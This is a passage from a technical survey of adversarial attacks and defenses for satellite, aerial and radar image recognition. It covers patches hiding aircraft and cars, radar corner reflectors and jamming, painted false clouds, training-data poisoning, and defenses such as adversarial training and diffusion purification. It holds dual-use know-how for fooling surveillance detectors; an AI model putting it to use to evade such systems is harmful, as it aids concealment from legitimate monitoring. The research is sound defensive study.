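The cutoff of 0.2 is also below the threshold of about 0.45 that Mei and colleagues describe as usual. A plane detected with a confidence of 0.3 adds to the detector's average, although most systems would not display it. In this respect, the test may understate how well the patches hide planes.

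Confidence scores also aren't directly comparable across detectors. Without a patch, Swin averaged 1.00 and a detector called ATSS averaged 0.71 on the same 18 planes, so a drop to 0.6 would be much larger for Swin than for ATSS.

The test covers one kind of object in one model scene. It does not count false alarms, so a detector that missed the planes but reported several ships on the patterned ground would score the same as one that reported nothing, though an analyst would react very differently to the two. The detectors also date from before 2023, and newer designs may respond differently.

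### From a drone to a satellite

Du and colleagues had satellites in mind, but their cameras were no more than 60 meters from the cars. Pixel size is the most obvious obstacle to hiding cars from satellites this way. At 30 centimeters per pixel, the 1-square-meter roof sheet covers about 4 by 3 pixels of a car that is roughly 15 by 6. The ground strips are 20 centimeters wide, less than one pixel, so the sensor would mix their colors with the road. At 10 meters per pixel, the resolution of Sentinel-2, the roof sheet would fill 1% of a pixel.

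A patch can work without fine detail. In digital tests of the 2022 patches, Lian and colleagues found that patterns of 50 by 50 pixels did about as well as those of 150 by 150 against most detectors. Against YOLOv3, for example, both left 59% of average precision. Woo and Lee shrink each image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection. If such an image showed 30 meters of street, the roof sheet would cover about 10 by 7 pixels.

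To cover as many pixels in a 30-centimeter satellite image, the sheet would have to measure about 3 by 2 meters, which is wider than most cars. It would hide much of the car with or without a pattern. An optimized roof patch may therefore have little advantage over an ordinary cover for hiding cars, although only a test at satellite resolution could settle this.

Aircraft are larger, so a pattern around one could keep much of its structure in the image. A plane 40 meters long covers about 133 pixels at 30 centimeters per pixel. But the pattern itself would have to be very large. A square 10 centimeters wide in the 1:400 model corresponds to one 40 meters wide in reality, so each plane would need 1,600 square meters of printed surface, about the area of six tennis courts. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 study by Li, Li and colleagues that tries to balance the strength of a background patch against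 its area, which suggests that researchers see the size as a practical problem.

A scale model can match the number of pixels a plane covers in a satellite image, but not the effect of the atmosphere, where haze would weaken the pattern's contrast. Sun, rain and dirt would also fade the colors over weeks of use, and the satellite would pass over at different angles. A patch for real use would have to work under all these conditions at once, whereas the experiments varied only a few conditions at a time.

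Human review is another obstacle, because an analyst who opened the image would see brightly patterned squares on an airfield, and these might attract more attention than the planes. The attack is most useful where software screens far more images than people can look at and passes on only those with detections, since an image in which the detector finds nothing might never reach an analyst.

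## How do attacks on radar and multispectral images differ?

Attacking radar images requires changing how a scene reflects microwaves, while attacking multispectral images requires a pattern that works in bands people cannot see. Printed colors like those of the aircraft patches would barely affect a radar image. In simulations, four metal reflectors around a vehicle fooled a radar classifier on 69% of images, and a painted field made a cloud detector reject up to 88% of clear scenes. Neither research team tested its attack on a real sensor.

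### How a radar forms an image

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it, but two objects at the same distance are harder to tell apart. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the beam of a 1-meter antenna is about 140 meters wide at a distance of 4.5 kilometers, which is far too wide to outline a tank.

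SAR solves this by combining the echoes it collects along a stretch of its path, as if one antenna were as long as that stretch. The smallest separations it can resolve are

along the line of sight: c / (2B)

along the flight path: about λ / (2φ)

where c is the speed of light, B is the pulse's range of frequencies, λ is the wavelength, and φ is the angle, in radians, that the radar sweeps as seen from the target. Most research on SAR attacks uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that US defense agencies collected from an aircraft in the 1990s. Its radar had a B of 0.59 gigahertz and swept about 3 degrees per image, so it could resolve details of 25 to 31 centimeters. At 4.5 kilometers, 3 degrees is about 230 meters of flight.

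The method works only because the radar records each echo's phase (its position in the wave's cycle) as well as its strength. Phase also causes speckle, the grain that covers SAR images. One pixel of bare field contains many stones and clods, each with its own echo. Two echoes of strength 1 add up to 2 if their waves line up and to 0 if they are opposed. Moving one stone 8 millimeters farther from the radar is enough to change the sum from 2 to 0. Even a uniform field therefore has bright and dark pixels in no apparent order.

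Speckle stays the same if the radar returns to exactly the same position but changes when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees, so a faint perturbation fitted to one speckle pattern may fail on the next pass. Lemeire, Law and colleagues note in *SAIPAS* (2025) that some digital attacks suppress speckle during optimization to transfer better to other networks.

The viewing angle also changes how the target looks. The side of a vehicle facing the radar appears bright, and the ground behind the vehicle is in radar shadow because the pulses do not reach it. If the vehicle turns, different edges and corners appear bright.

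### Why most pixel changes are impossible

Digital attacks such as FGSM also work on SAR images. Lemeire and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which Chen, Xu and colleagues found that these attacks fool networks more often and transfer better on radar images than on optical ones. But the radar system computes its images internally, and Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that an attacker would find it hard to break in and edit them. Placing objects on the ground is more practical.

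Physical objects can produce only a small fraction of the possible pixel changes in a radar image. Even a tiny reflector appears as a bright spot surrounded by fainter side lobes, so it can't brighten one pixel without changing its neighbors. An object in the radar shadow receives almost no signal and barely shows up. Most gradient attacks ignore these limits and change every pixel separately, so the resulting images may be impossible to reproduce with real objects.

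### Adding scatterers to a vehicle

A scatterer is anything that sends microwaves back to the radar, such as a metal sphere, an edge or a corner. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, optimized a few added scatterers instead of the pixels. A standard physical model describes each scatterer by seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. The attack solves

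maximize L(f(x + I(θ)), y)

where L is the classification loss, as in the optical attacks, θ contains the seven numbers for each scatterer, and I(θ) is the image that the scatterers would produce. The attack begins with 100 random arrangements and adjusts them for up to 90 steps.

Peng and colleagues tested eight networks on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had labeled correctly. In white-box attacks, one scatterer fooled the networks on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. Arrangements of three scatterers computed on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks on 33.0% of images on average.

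The simulation adds the brightness of the scatterers to that of the original image. How real echoes combine depends on their phases, so a scatterer on a vehicle could also cancel part of the vehicle's echo. The attack may also place scatterers in the radar shadow, where a real one would hardly show up.

Ye and colleagues corrected the second problem by adding a score that rewards keeping scatterers on the vehicle. If the optimization moves one off, the gradient of this score pulls it back. In simulations on 100 MSTAR images and nine classifiers, their attack succeeded much more often than the 2022 method when only scatterers on the vehicle counted. This rule put the 2022 method at a disadvantage, because that method was designed to allow scatterers elsewhere and the rule discarded them. Still, keeping scatterers on the vehicle is more practical, because they can be fixed to it and move with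 it.

### SAIPAS: reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

Both attacks optimize the scatterers for a single image taken from a known direction. An attacker on the ground often won't know where the radar will be. SAIPAS, which Lemeire and colleagues first published in November 2025, searches for an arrangement that works from every direction.

It uses corner reflectors, each made of three square metal plates at right angles, 30 centimeters on a side. A corner reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of horizontal viewing angle, so four of them, facing directions 90 degrees apart, cover the full circle. As one drops out of view, the next appears. SAIPAS maximizes the average loss over many viewing angles:

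maximize (1/N) × Σ L(f(scene from angle n + reflectors from angle n), y)

For each angle, it calculates the echoes from 15 possible paths between the plates, with one, two or three bounces, and forms an image from them using the same steps as a SAR system. A genetic algorithm then searches for good positions and orientations for the plates by repeatedly combining and altering the best arrangements found so far.

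The table shows how often the attack fooled AConvNet, a classifier designed for SAR, on MSTAR images that it had labeled correctly.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, random positions | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimized | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimized | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimized | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimized | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
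| 1, optimized | Exact angle | 99.2% |

Bright spots in random places, used as a control, had little effect in the radar tests, so the attack depends on their exact positions. In the optical tests with car-roof patches, by contrast, a random pattern halved the detector's scores in one scene. The need for exact positions also makes the radar attack fragile. Lemeire and colleagues assume that the attacker can place and aim each reflector precisely and knows the radar's technical specifications. Some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a sensor on the vehicle. If the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, the attacker has to set them up again.

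The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector. It also ignores the vehicle's radar shadow, so it may count reflectors that the vehicle would hide. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would look next to a vehicle. They report that no one has yet physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system.

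### Darkening ships with a jamming signal

Corner reflectors can only reflect the radar's own signal. A jammer transmits one, which in principle gives the attacker more control over the image. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, published in April 2026, modeled a patch on this idea. Ships usually look brighter than the sea around them, and a pasted patch would stand out, so the attack subtracts a pattern from the ship's pixels instead:

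x* = x − M ⊙ p

As with optical patches, x is the image, p is the pattern, and the mask M selects the pixels to change. The method sets the ratio between the pattern's average brightness and that of the area it covers. If the area averages 120 and the ratio is 0.5, the pattern averages 60, which halves the ship's brightness.

In a white-box attack on 100 test images from the SAR-Ship-Dataset, the patch lowered the AP50 of the detector YOLOv5-M from about 97 to 37.2. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. An attacker trying to hide a ship would not want the false alarms, because they could draw an analyst's attention to the image.

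The best competing patch lowered AP50 only to 64.0. But the researchers placed the competing patches at random and used the correct labels to put their own directly on the ships, so the comparison is weak evidence about which pattern is better.

All of these tests were digital. A jammer can darken a ship only if its signal arrives in the opposite phase to the ship's echo. If the echo has a strength of 1 and the jamming signal 0.4, opposite phases leave 0.6. A quarter-cycle error, about a centimeter of path at common radar wavelengths, makes the ship slightly brighter, at 1.08. The jammer would need this precision for every part of the pattern while the radar flies past. Zhang and colleagues describe jamming as a possible way to carry out the attack but did not simulate the radar signals in their tests.

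### SRAW: warping the image

Unlike SAIPAS, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) prioritizes inconspicuous changes over physical realism. The attack divides the image into a 3-by-3 grid and moves the center point of each cell, stretching the image smoothly between these points. It allows only small shifts in the central cell, which contains the vehicle, and larger ones in the eight background cells.

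In white-box tests on MSTAR, SRAW succeeded on 78.6% of images on average across eight networks, compared with 74.1% for the best of eight other attacks. PGD, which changes pixel values directly, reached 73.0%. AutoAttack's success rates on optical scenes were close to 100%, so the MSTAR tests probably set strict limits on the size of the changes.

The attack exploits a reliance on background that classifiers can learn from MSTAR. Zhang and colleagues found that a network's attention often fell more on the ground than on the vehicle. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a network can learn to recognize the scene instead of the vehicle. SRAW's success may therefore partly reflect a flaw in the dataset, and a classifier trained on vehicles in many locations might resist the attack better.

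SRAW currently requires access to the image file, because an attacker cannot stretch the ground around a tank to match the computed warp. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out the attack physically remains challenging, but suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends the radar false echoes, might eventually make it possible.

Attacks on SAR images may not need to be inconspicuous. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people find these images hard to read and rely on software to interpret them, so bright spots from reflectors matter less than a colorful square would in a photograph. A trained radar analyst might still recognize a corner reflector, and none of these studies tested its attack on human analysts.

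### Painting a false cloud

Multispectral sensors record reflected sunlight, so paint can affect them, but it must have the right brightness in each band. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) studied an attack on a network designed for the European satellite PhiSat-1. The network runs on board and discards cloudy images to save bandwidth. If an attacker makes the network classify a clear scene as cloudy, the satellite discards the image before any analyst can see it.

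The detector uses three of the 13 bands in a Sentinel-2 image: band 1 (violet-blue), band 2 (blue) and band 8 (near-infrared). A person looking at the same scene sees bands 2, 3 and 4 (blue, green and red). The pattern therefore has to mislead the detector in bands 1, 2 and 8 and resemble the surrounding ground in bands 2, 3 and 4, so only band 2 has to meet both requirements.

The attacker can't choose a separate brightness for every band, because each paint has a fixed spectrum. Du and colleagues measured 80 exterior paints, accounted for the spectrum of sunlight, and calculated each paint's brightness in all 13 bands. Every pixel of their pattern is a mixture of these paints. If one paint has a brightness of 0.2 in blue and 0.8 in near-infrared, and another has 0.4 in both, an equal mixture has 0.3 in blue and 0.6 in near-infrared.

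The optimization minimizes

L = L_cloud + 5 × L_paint + 0.05 × L_camouflage

L_cloud falls as the detector's confidence that cloud is present rises. L_paint is the difference between each mixture and the nearest single paint, and L_camouflage is the visible difference between the pattern and the local ground.

Du and colleagues rebuilt the detector, which classified 95% of its test images correctly, and pasted the patterns into 400 clear scenes that it had labeled correctly. The table shows how often the detector still labeled the scenes as clear.

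| Pattern | Clear scenes labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any brightness in each band | 3% |
| Paint mixtures | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 37% |

Each physical requirement weakened the attack, but even the weakest pattern made the detector reject 63% of the clear scenes. The pattern covered less than 4% of each scene, whereas the detector's training labels marked a scene as cloudy only if cloud covered more than 30% of it in the first stage of training and more than 70% in the second.

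The pattern would measure 2 by 2 kilometers on the ground. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms are larger. They tested the attack only digitally because they could not afford to paint such an area and had no satellite under their control. Dividing the pattern into four squares with the same total area made the attack much weaker, and the detector then labeled 62% to 87% of clear scenes correctly.

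### Do extra bands make networks more robust?

Extra bands gave strong protection against the painted cloud. Du and colleagues trained a detector on all 13 bands and optimized a new pattern against it, but the detector still labeled 96% of the clear scenes correctly. Doubling the size of the three-band detector helped far less; it labeled 25% or 38% of them correctly, depending on the design.

A likely reason is that no mixture of the 80 paints looks like cloud in all 13 bands. The attack might be even harder in real conditions. Sentinel-2's band for thin, high cloud uses a wavelength that water vapor absorbs almost completely, so hardly any light from paint on low ground would reach the satellite in that band. An attacker who edits the image file faces neither obstacle, but Du and colleagues did not test the 13-band detector against pixel changes that were not restricted to the paints.

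Two 2023 studies from the same US laboratory examined adding only near-infrared to red, green and blue (RGB). Both compared early fusion, which feeds all four bands into one network, with late fusion, which runs RGB and near-infrared through separate networks and merges their features near the end.

For classification, near-infrared made little difference to robustness against corruptions. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023, *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*) trained networks to sort satellite images of aircraft into five roles, such as fighter or large transport. All the designs were about 92% accurate on clean images, and they lost similar amounts of accuracy when 15 corruptions based on ImageNet-C were applied to every band.

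The networks did use the bands differently. To measure this, Godfrey and colleagues replaced one image's near-infrared band with another's and calculated

reliance = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the swap) / normal accuracy

A fall from 92% to 69%, for example, would give a reliance of 0.25. They did the same with RGB. Early-fusion classifiers relied more on RGB, and late-fusion classifiers relied more on near-infrared. In segmentation, both designs relied more on RGB, and corrupting only RGB did almost as much damage as corrupting everything. The segmentation results are less certain because they come from only one trained network per design.

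Near-infrared helped much more in a segmentation study that modeled weather separately for each band, *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations and data poisoning* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers note that fresh snow reflects nearly all visible light but only about 60% of near-infrared, and that near-infrared passes through haze more easily, so they weakened the simulated snow and haze in that band. The table gives the segmentation scores as average IoU, with the snow and haze scores averaged over five severity levels.

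| Bands used for segmentation | Clean | Snow | Fog or haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 76.1 | 46 | 47 |
| Near-infrared only | 75.7 | 60 | 67 |
| Both, early fusion | 76.9 | 65 | 61 |
| Both, late fusion | 76.4 | 50 | 53 |

Part of the advantage comes from the test itself, which damaged the near-infrared band less. There is a sound physical reason for this, but only real snowy and hazy images could confirm the size of the effect. The difference between early and late fusion is harder to explain this way, since both received the same images. It suggests that the extra band can help in bad weather only if the network has learned to rely on it.

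Bishoff and colleagues also tested attacks, but on the training data instead of the test images. In one version, they added a small black mark to 10% of the training images and relabeled the foliage in them as buildings. The trained networks labeled 92% to 94% of foliage pixels as buildings in images with the mark. RGB and fused networks were about equally vulnerable. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that extra bands reduce robustness to attack, but most differences were about a percentage point or less, too small to support that conclusion.

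*Any-Optical-Model* (2025) addresses missing bands with a foundation model that accepts any combination of bands. The model was 95.5% accurate on the Sentinel-2 scene dataset EuroSAT with only three bands available. This is useful when a sensor fails or a different satellite supplies the images, but it does not measure resistance to attack. Hyperspectral images may have an additional weakness because they contain many narrow bands, and neighboring bands are highly correlated. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) argues that a perturbation can spread across these bands and distort the spectrum that the network uses to identify a material.

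## Which defenses against adversarial attacks have been tested?

Researchers have tested defenses that retrain the network, change its design, or clean each image before classification. Most of these defenses improved results against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them, which is an easy test. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by designing a car-roof patch specifically against their own training method for car detectors. With this patch, the detector trained with their method had an average confidence of 0.62, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary fine-tuned detector. A patch optimized differently lowered the first detector's confidence to 0.48.

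### An attacker who knows the defense

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and optimizes the attack against it. A defense that hasn't been tested this way can look far stronger than it is. For example, an operator might average every block of four pixels before classification. An attacker who doesn't know this might raise two pixels in a block by 8 brightness steps and lower the other two by 8. The changes cancel in the average, so the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack.

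An attacker who knows about the averaging can include it when computing the gradient, which gives the same direction for all four pixels in a block. Raising all four by 8 also raises their average by 8. The averaging may still weaken the attack, because the attacker has fewer independent values to choose. But testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the averaging would make the defense look perfect.

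Some defenses keep attackers from getting a useful gradient but leave the model vulnerable. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded result. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a simple gradient attack makes no progress. The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. If a defense adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

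Wang and colleagues computed a patch on their original car detector that lowered its average confidence to 0.14. After they fine-tuned the detector on images of the street in question, the same patch lowered it only to 0.36, so fine-tuning appeared to help. But a new patch computed on the fine-tuned detector lowered its average confidence to 0.14 again.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images generated during training. Its objective combines an attack with ordinary learning:

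minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacks on scene classifiers. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the training program solves approximately with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts θ to classify the attacked images correctly and repeats the process on the next batch. Because it recomputes the attack as the network changes, the attacked images stay difficult to classify. With five attack steps per batch, training takes roughly six times as much computation as usual.

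This defense is fairly simple to test adaptively. It lies entirely in the network's parameters, so a strong white-box attack on the finished network already accounts for it.

Xu, Du and Zhang, whose 2020 study tested attacks on scene classifiers, also developed a version for overhead images called remote sensing adversarial training (RSAT). It makes two changes. The network first trains on clean images alone, and the later adversarial phase uses a loss that counts both versions of every image:

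L_RSAT = L(f(x*), y) + L(f(x), y)

where x* is the attacked image and x the clean one. The clean term is there to keep the network accurate on ordinary images.

In October 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* compared RSAT with plain adversarial training on four hyperspectral datasets, each showing a single place. The networks label the land cover at each pixel. The attacks could change each value by up to 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network in percent, and "PGD" is a 50-step attack.

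| Scene | Clean, plain | Clean, RSAT | PGD, plain | PGD, RSAT | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, RSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 28.8 | 72.9 | 25.2 |
| Salinas | 87.2 | 99.6 | 86.4 | 62.9 | Not run | Not run |
| Houston | 92.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 3.6 |
| Washington | 88.1 | 94.3 | 77.9 | 40.0 | 77.8 | 36.9 |

RSAT was more accurate on clean images in three of the four scenes, but far less accurate under attack in all four. The initial training on clean images seems to be the main cause. Adding only this step to plain adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 13 to 38 points. Adding only the combined loss lowered it by 12 points on Pavia, 5 on Houston and 38 on Washington, and made almost no difference on Salinas.

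According to the study, this happens because training on clean images makes the network overconfident about them. Some of the runs may also have trained poorly. On Houston, the initial clean training lowered clean accuracy to 41% when used alone, but RSAT, which includes the same step, reached 96%. The result is a reason not to assume that RSAT suits hyperspectral images, but it provides little evidence about how RSAT performs on the optical and radar scenes for which Xu, Du and Zhang designed it.

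Testing a defense against only one attack can also make it look stronger than it is. With plain adversarial training, the Houston network labeled 84% of pixels correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 34% under PGD and 28% under AutoAttack.

Another weakness of plain adversarial training was that many of the remaining errors fell into a single class, such as meadows on Pavia. The researchers did not find this pattern on two optical datasets, EuroSAT and SAT-4. They traced the pattern to the spectra, measuring how different two classes are by the angle between their average spectra. On Pavia, the attack reduced the average angle between bare soil and the other classes from 71 to 54 degrees.

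One of their remedies, AT-HARL, therefore changes the loss to give more weight to classes whose spectra resemble others and to rare classes that the network often gets wrong. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 72.9% to 76.9% on Pavia, from 27.5% to 31.6% on Houston and from 77.8% to 89.5% on Washington. Clean accuracy also rose in all four scenes. But the gain depends on the settings. With a larger weight on the spectral term, accuracy under AutoAttack on Houston was 21%, lower than with plain adversarial training.

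The other remedy, AT-RA, applies random rotations, shifts and contrast changes before computing the attack. It raised the RCCA network's accuracy on Pavia under PGD from 74.0% to 97.4%, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy. Such a small loss can also mean that PGD failed because the gradients were misleading, so the result needs checking with AutoAttack or an attack that uses no gradients.

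### Networks that use the whole scene

A different approach is to design a network that is harder to fool even with ordinary training. The self-attention context network (SACNet), which Xu, Du and Zhang introduced in 2021, uses attention to relate each pixel to others across the scene, whereas an ordinary convolutional network labels a pixel mostly from its neighbors. In SACNet, a change to one pixel can affect the features of many others, which may make it harder for an attacker to push them all toward wrong labels at once.

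The October 2025 study tested SACNet and five other networks, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives the percent accuracy of five of the six under the 50-step PGD attack, with ordinary training first in each cell and adversarial training second. SSFCN and DilatedFCN are convolutional designs, while the other three add context or attention.

| Network | Pavia | Salinas | Houston | Washington |
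|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFCN | 13.5 / 23.4 | 9.5 / 15.1 | 12.7 / 31.7 | 73.5 / 75.1 |
| DilatedFCN | 51.4 / 69.6 | 44.9 / 50.7 | 42.1 / 48.0 | 63.5 / 74.5 |
| RCCA | 67.3 / 74.0 | 46.8 / 65.0 | 59.7 / 65.4 | 26.3 / 41.3 |
| SACNet | 65.0 / 71.5 | 63.5 / 69.8 | 76.8 / 82.5 | 85.1 / 87.1 |
| S³ANet | 78.7 / 86.4 | 76.3 / 89.2 | 71.3 / 79.4 | 86.3 / 87.6 |

With ordinary training, SACNet beat both convolutional networks in every scene, with no visible loss of accuracy on clean images, where it scored 95% to 98%. S³ANet, a 2024 design that combines spatial features at several scales with attention across the bands, beat SACNet in three of the four scenes. Context does not guarantee robustness, however, since RCCA also uses it and was by far the weakest network on Washington.

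Adversarial training improved every network in the table, so the two approaches can work together. It changed clean accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, which is unusually small, since Wang and colleagues cite losses of up to 20% for this kind of training elsewhere.

The ordinarily trained networks also look surprisingly robust. On the optical scenes of AID, AutoAttack reduced every ordinary classifier's accuracy to almost zero. The results in the table are for PGD, which may explain part of the difference. Determining how much of SACNet's lead is real would require comparing it with the convolutional networks under AutoAttack.

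An older design, ADE-Net, uses several networks. In *Improving Hyperspectral Adversarial Robustness Under Multiple Attacks*, Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh (2022) trained one network to recognize which attack had produced an input and pass the input to an expert network trained on that attack. They tested ADE-Net on three hyperspectral scenes with perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times 8/255 if the inputs run from 0 to 1. It beat a single network trained on all the attacks by at most about 4 points.

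Most of that small gain may not come from choosing the right expert. With four attacks on the Indian Pines scene, ADE-Net identified the attack correctly only 48% of the time, yet its final accuracy was about a percentage point higher than the single network's. Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh did not report an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the design could try to mislead the first network and the experts together.

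### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification cleans an image before classification to remove adversarial perturbations. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so it suits operators who cannot retrain theirs. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2024) presents UAD-RS, a purification defense built from a diffusion model, which is a type of network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

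The diffusion model first trains on clean images. The training program adds random noise of varying strength, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To purify an attacked image x*, the system then takes two steps:

1. It adds noise equivalent to T steps of the diffusion process: noisy image = √a × x* + √(1 − a) × noise. The number a is close to 1 for small T and falls as T grows.
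2. It runs the diffusion model T times, removing a little noise each time, and passes the result to the classifier.

Suppose a is 0.9 and brightness runs from −1 to 1. An attack of 8/255 changes a pixel by 0.063 on this scale, which the first step shrinks to 0.060. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large.

The second step matters more than the noise, which would not stop the attack alone because random changes mostly cancel out. The model has learned what clean satellite images look like, so it tends to rebuild roads and roofs and discard a faint pattern that it cannot distinguish from the noise.

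The difficulty is choosing T. If it is too small, part of the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the noise destroys detail that the model can only guess at. UAD-RS tries 12 values, from 10 to 120. For each one, it purifies 100 attacked images and compares the classifier's internal features on them with those on clean training images. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which for a single feature would be

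distance = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the purified and the clean images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean images. If purification with T = 30 gives 3 and 3, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. If T = 60 gives 4.5 and 2.5, the distance is 0.5, so T = 60 is the better choice. (The pseudocode in the paper picks the largest distance, which must be a slip.)

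Yu and colleagues tested UAD-RS against seven attacks on the UCMerced and AID scene datasets. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, in percent. Without purification, ResNet-18 labeled 96.4% of the clean images in each dataset correctly.

| Attack | UCMerced, no defense | UCMerced, purified | AID, no defense | AID, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9 | 78.0 | 15.3 | 66.5 |
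| Iterative FGSM | 0.0 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 66.9 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| Mixcut-Attack | 8.3 | 54.2 | 2.6 | 34.8 |
| Mixup-Attack | 3.6 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 34.5 |

Purification restored much of the lost accuracy, but on AID the classifier still mislabeled between a third and two thirds of the attacked images. Mixcut-Attack and Mixup-Attack remained the most damaging. They may simply change the pixels more than the other attacks do, but Yu and colleagues do not give the perturbation sizes.

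PSGAN, an older method that combines purification with adversarial training, did better than UAD-RS for this classifier under five of the seven attacks on AID, including FGSM, where it reached 80.5%. UAD-RS did better on most other combinations of classifier and attack, and it needs only one diffusion model per dataset. That diffusion model also has to suit the images it purifies. When Yu and colleagues purified AID images with a model trained on UCMerced, ResNet-18's accuracy under iterative FGSM was 37.4%, compared with 56.4% with the model trained on AID.

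UAD-RS gave mixed results for segmentation. On aerial images of Vaihingen, it raised the accuracy of the PSPNet model under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 59.2% to 77.8%, compared with 83.6% on clean images. On satellite images of Zurich, it slightly lowered the same model's accuracy under Mixup-Attack, from 54.9% to 53.1%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the very bright pixels in the Zurich images interfere with the added noise.

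None of these attacks was adaptive, because the researchers computed them on the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about UAD-RS could compute gradients through the noise and the denoising steps, though this would take far more computation. Choosing T also requires a sample of attacked images, but an operator might receive only one among thousands of clean images.

Yu and colleagues also did not measure accuracy on clean images after purification. This may be the most important omission, since an operator who cannot tell which images an attacker has altered would have to purify all of them. With T at 120, each image would need 120 passes through a large network.

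### Compression and smoothing

JPEG compression and smoothing filters clean an image with much less computation. They work best on perturbations that vary from pixel to pixel. Compression greatly weakened FogFool, the fog attack of Zhuang and colleagues, but the attack still fooled ResNet50 on nearly a third of the images.

Total variation minimization has also been tested as a defense. It discards half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the image as smoothly as possible. On DenseNet121, it reduced the success rates of PGD and AutoAttack from 100% to about 23%. FogFool's success rate fell only from 96% to 68%, because fog is already smooth and smoothing leaves most of it in place.

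These tests also used attackers who did not plan for the defense. FogFool happened to survive the filter because of its shape. An attacker who optimized the fog against the filter or the compression would probably succeed more often.

### A network that removes adversarial clouds

Sun, Fu and colleagues, in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2024), built both an attack that looks like cloud and a defense against it. Salient object detection outlines the objects that stand out in an image, without naming them. The attack, AdvCloud, produces

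attacked image = image × E × (1 − M) + M

where M is a cloud mask and E adjusts the brightness of the ground. It starts from an ordinary simulated cloud and tunes both in ten steps, changing M by at most 0.03 (about 8/255) and E by at most 0.06. A second network, trained to tell ordinary clouds from adversarial ones, keeps the result looking natural.

DefenseNet is a defense network that turns attacked images back into clean ones before detection. It trains on AdvCloud images and on versions with random noise added to E and M, so that it learns to handle more than one specific attack. Sun and colleagues tested it on the EORSSD dataset with the detector DAFNet. The table gives the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The last column is for a version of DefenseNet built on FFA-Net, an existing haze-removal network.

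| Image | No defense | DefenseNet | DefenseNet on FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud, no attack | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| AdvCloud | 0.257 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| FGSM | 0.288 | 0.647 | 0.700 |
| PGD | 0.138 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.133 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

DefenseNet almost completely removed the effect of AdvCloud, the attack it was trained on. It helped less against the five other attacks tested, which add perturbations of up to 8/255 to images with ordinary cloud. Without the noise added during training, the average F-measure over all six attacks was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

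The original DefenseNet lowered performance on ordinary cloudy images by 0.05, but the FFA-Net version did not lower it. On cloud-free images, the detector scored 0.905 without DefenseNet, and the comparison does not include its score with DefenseNet.

Sun and colleagues describe the defense against AdvCloud as "white-box", but they computed the attack on the detector without DefenseNet, so the attack was not adaptive. An adaptive version would be easy to run because DefenseNet is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and an attacker could optimize the cloud through both networks at once.

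### ARMOR: training a detector against roof patches

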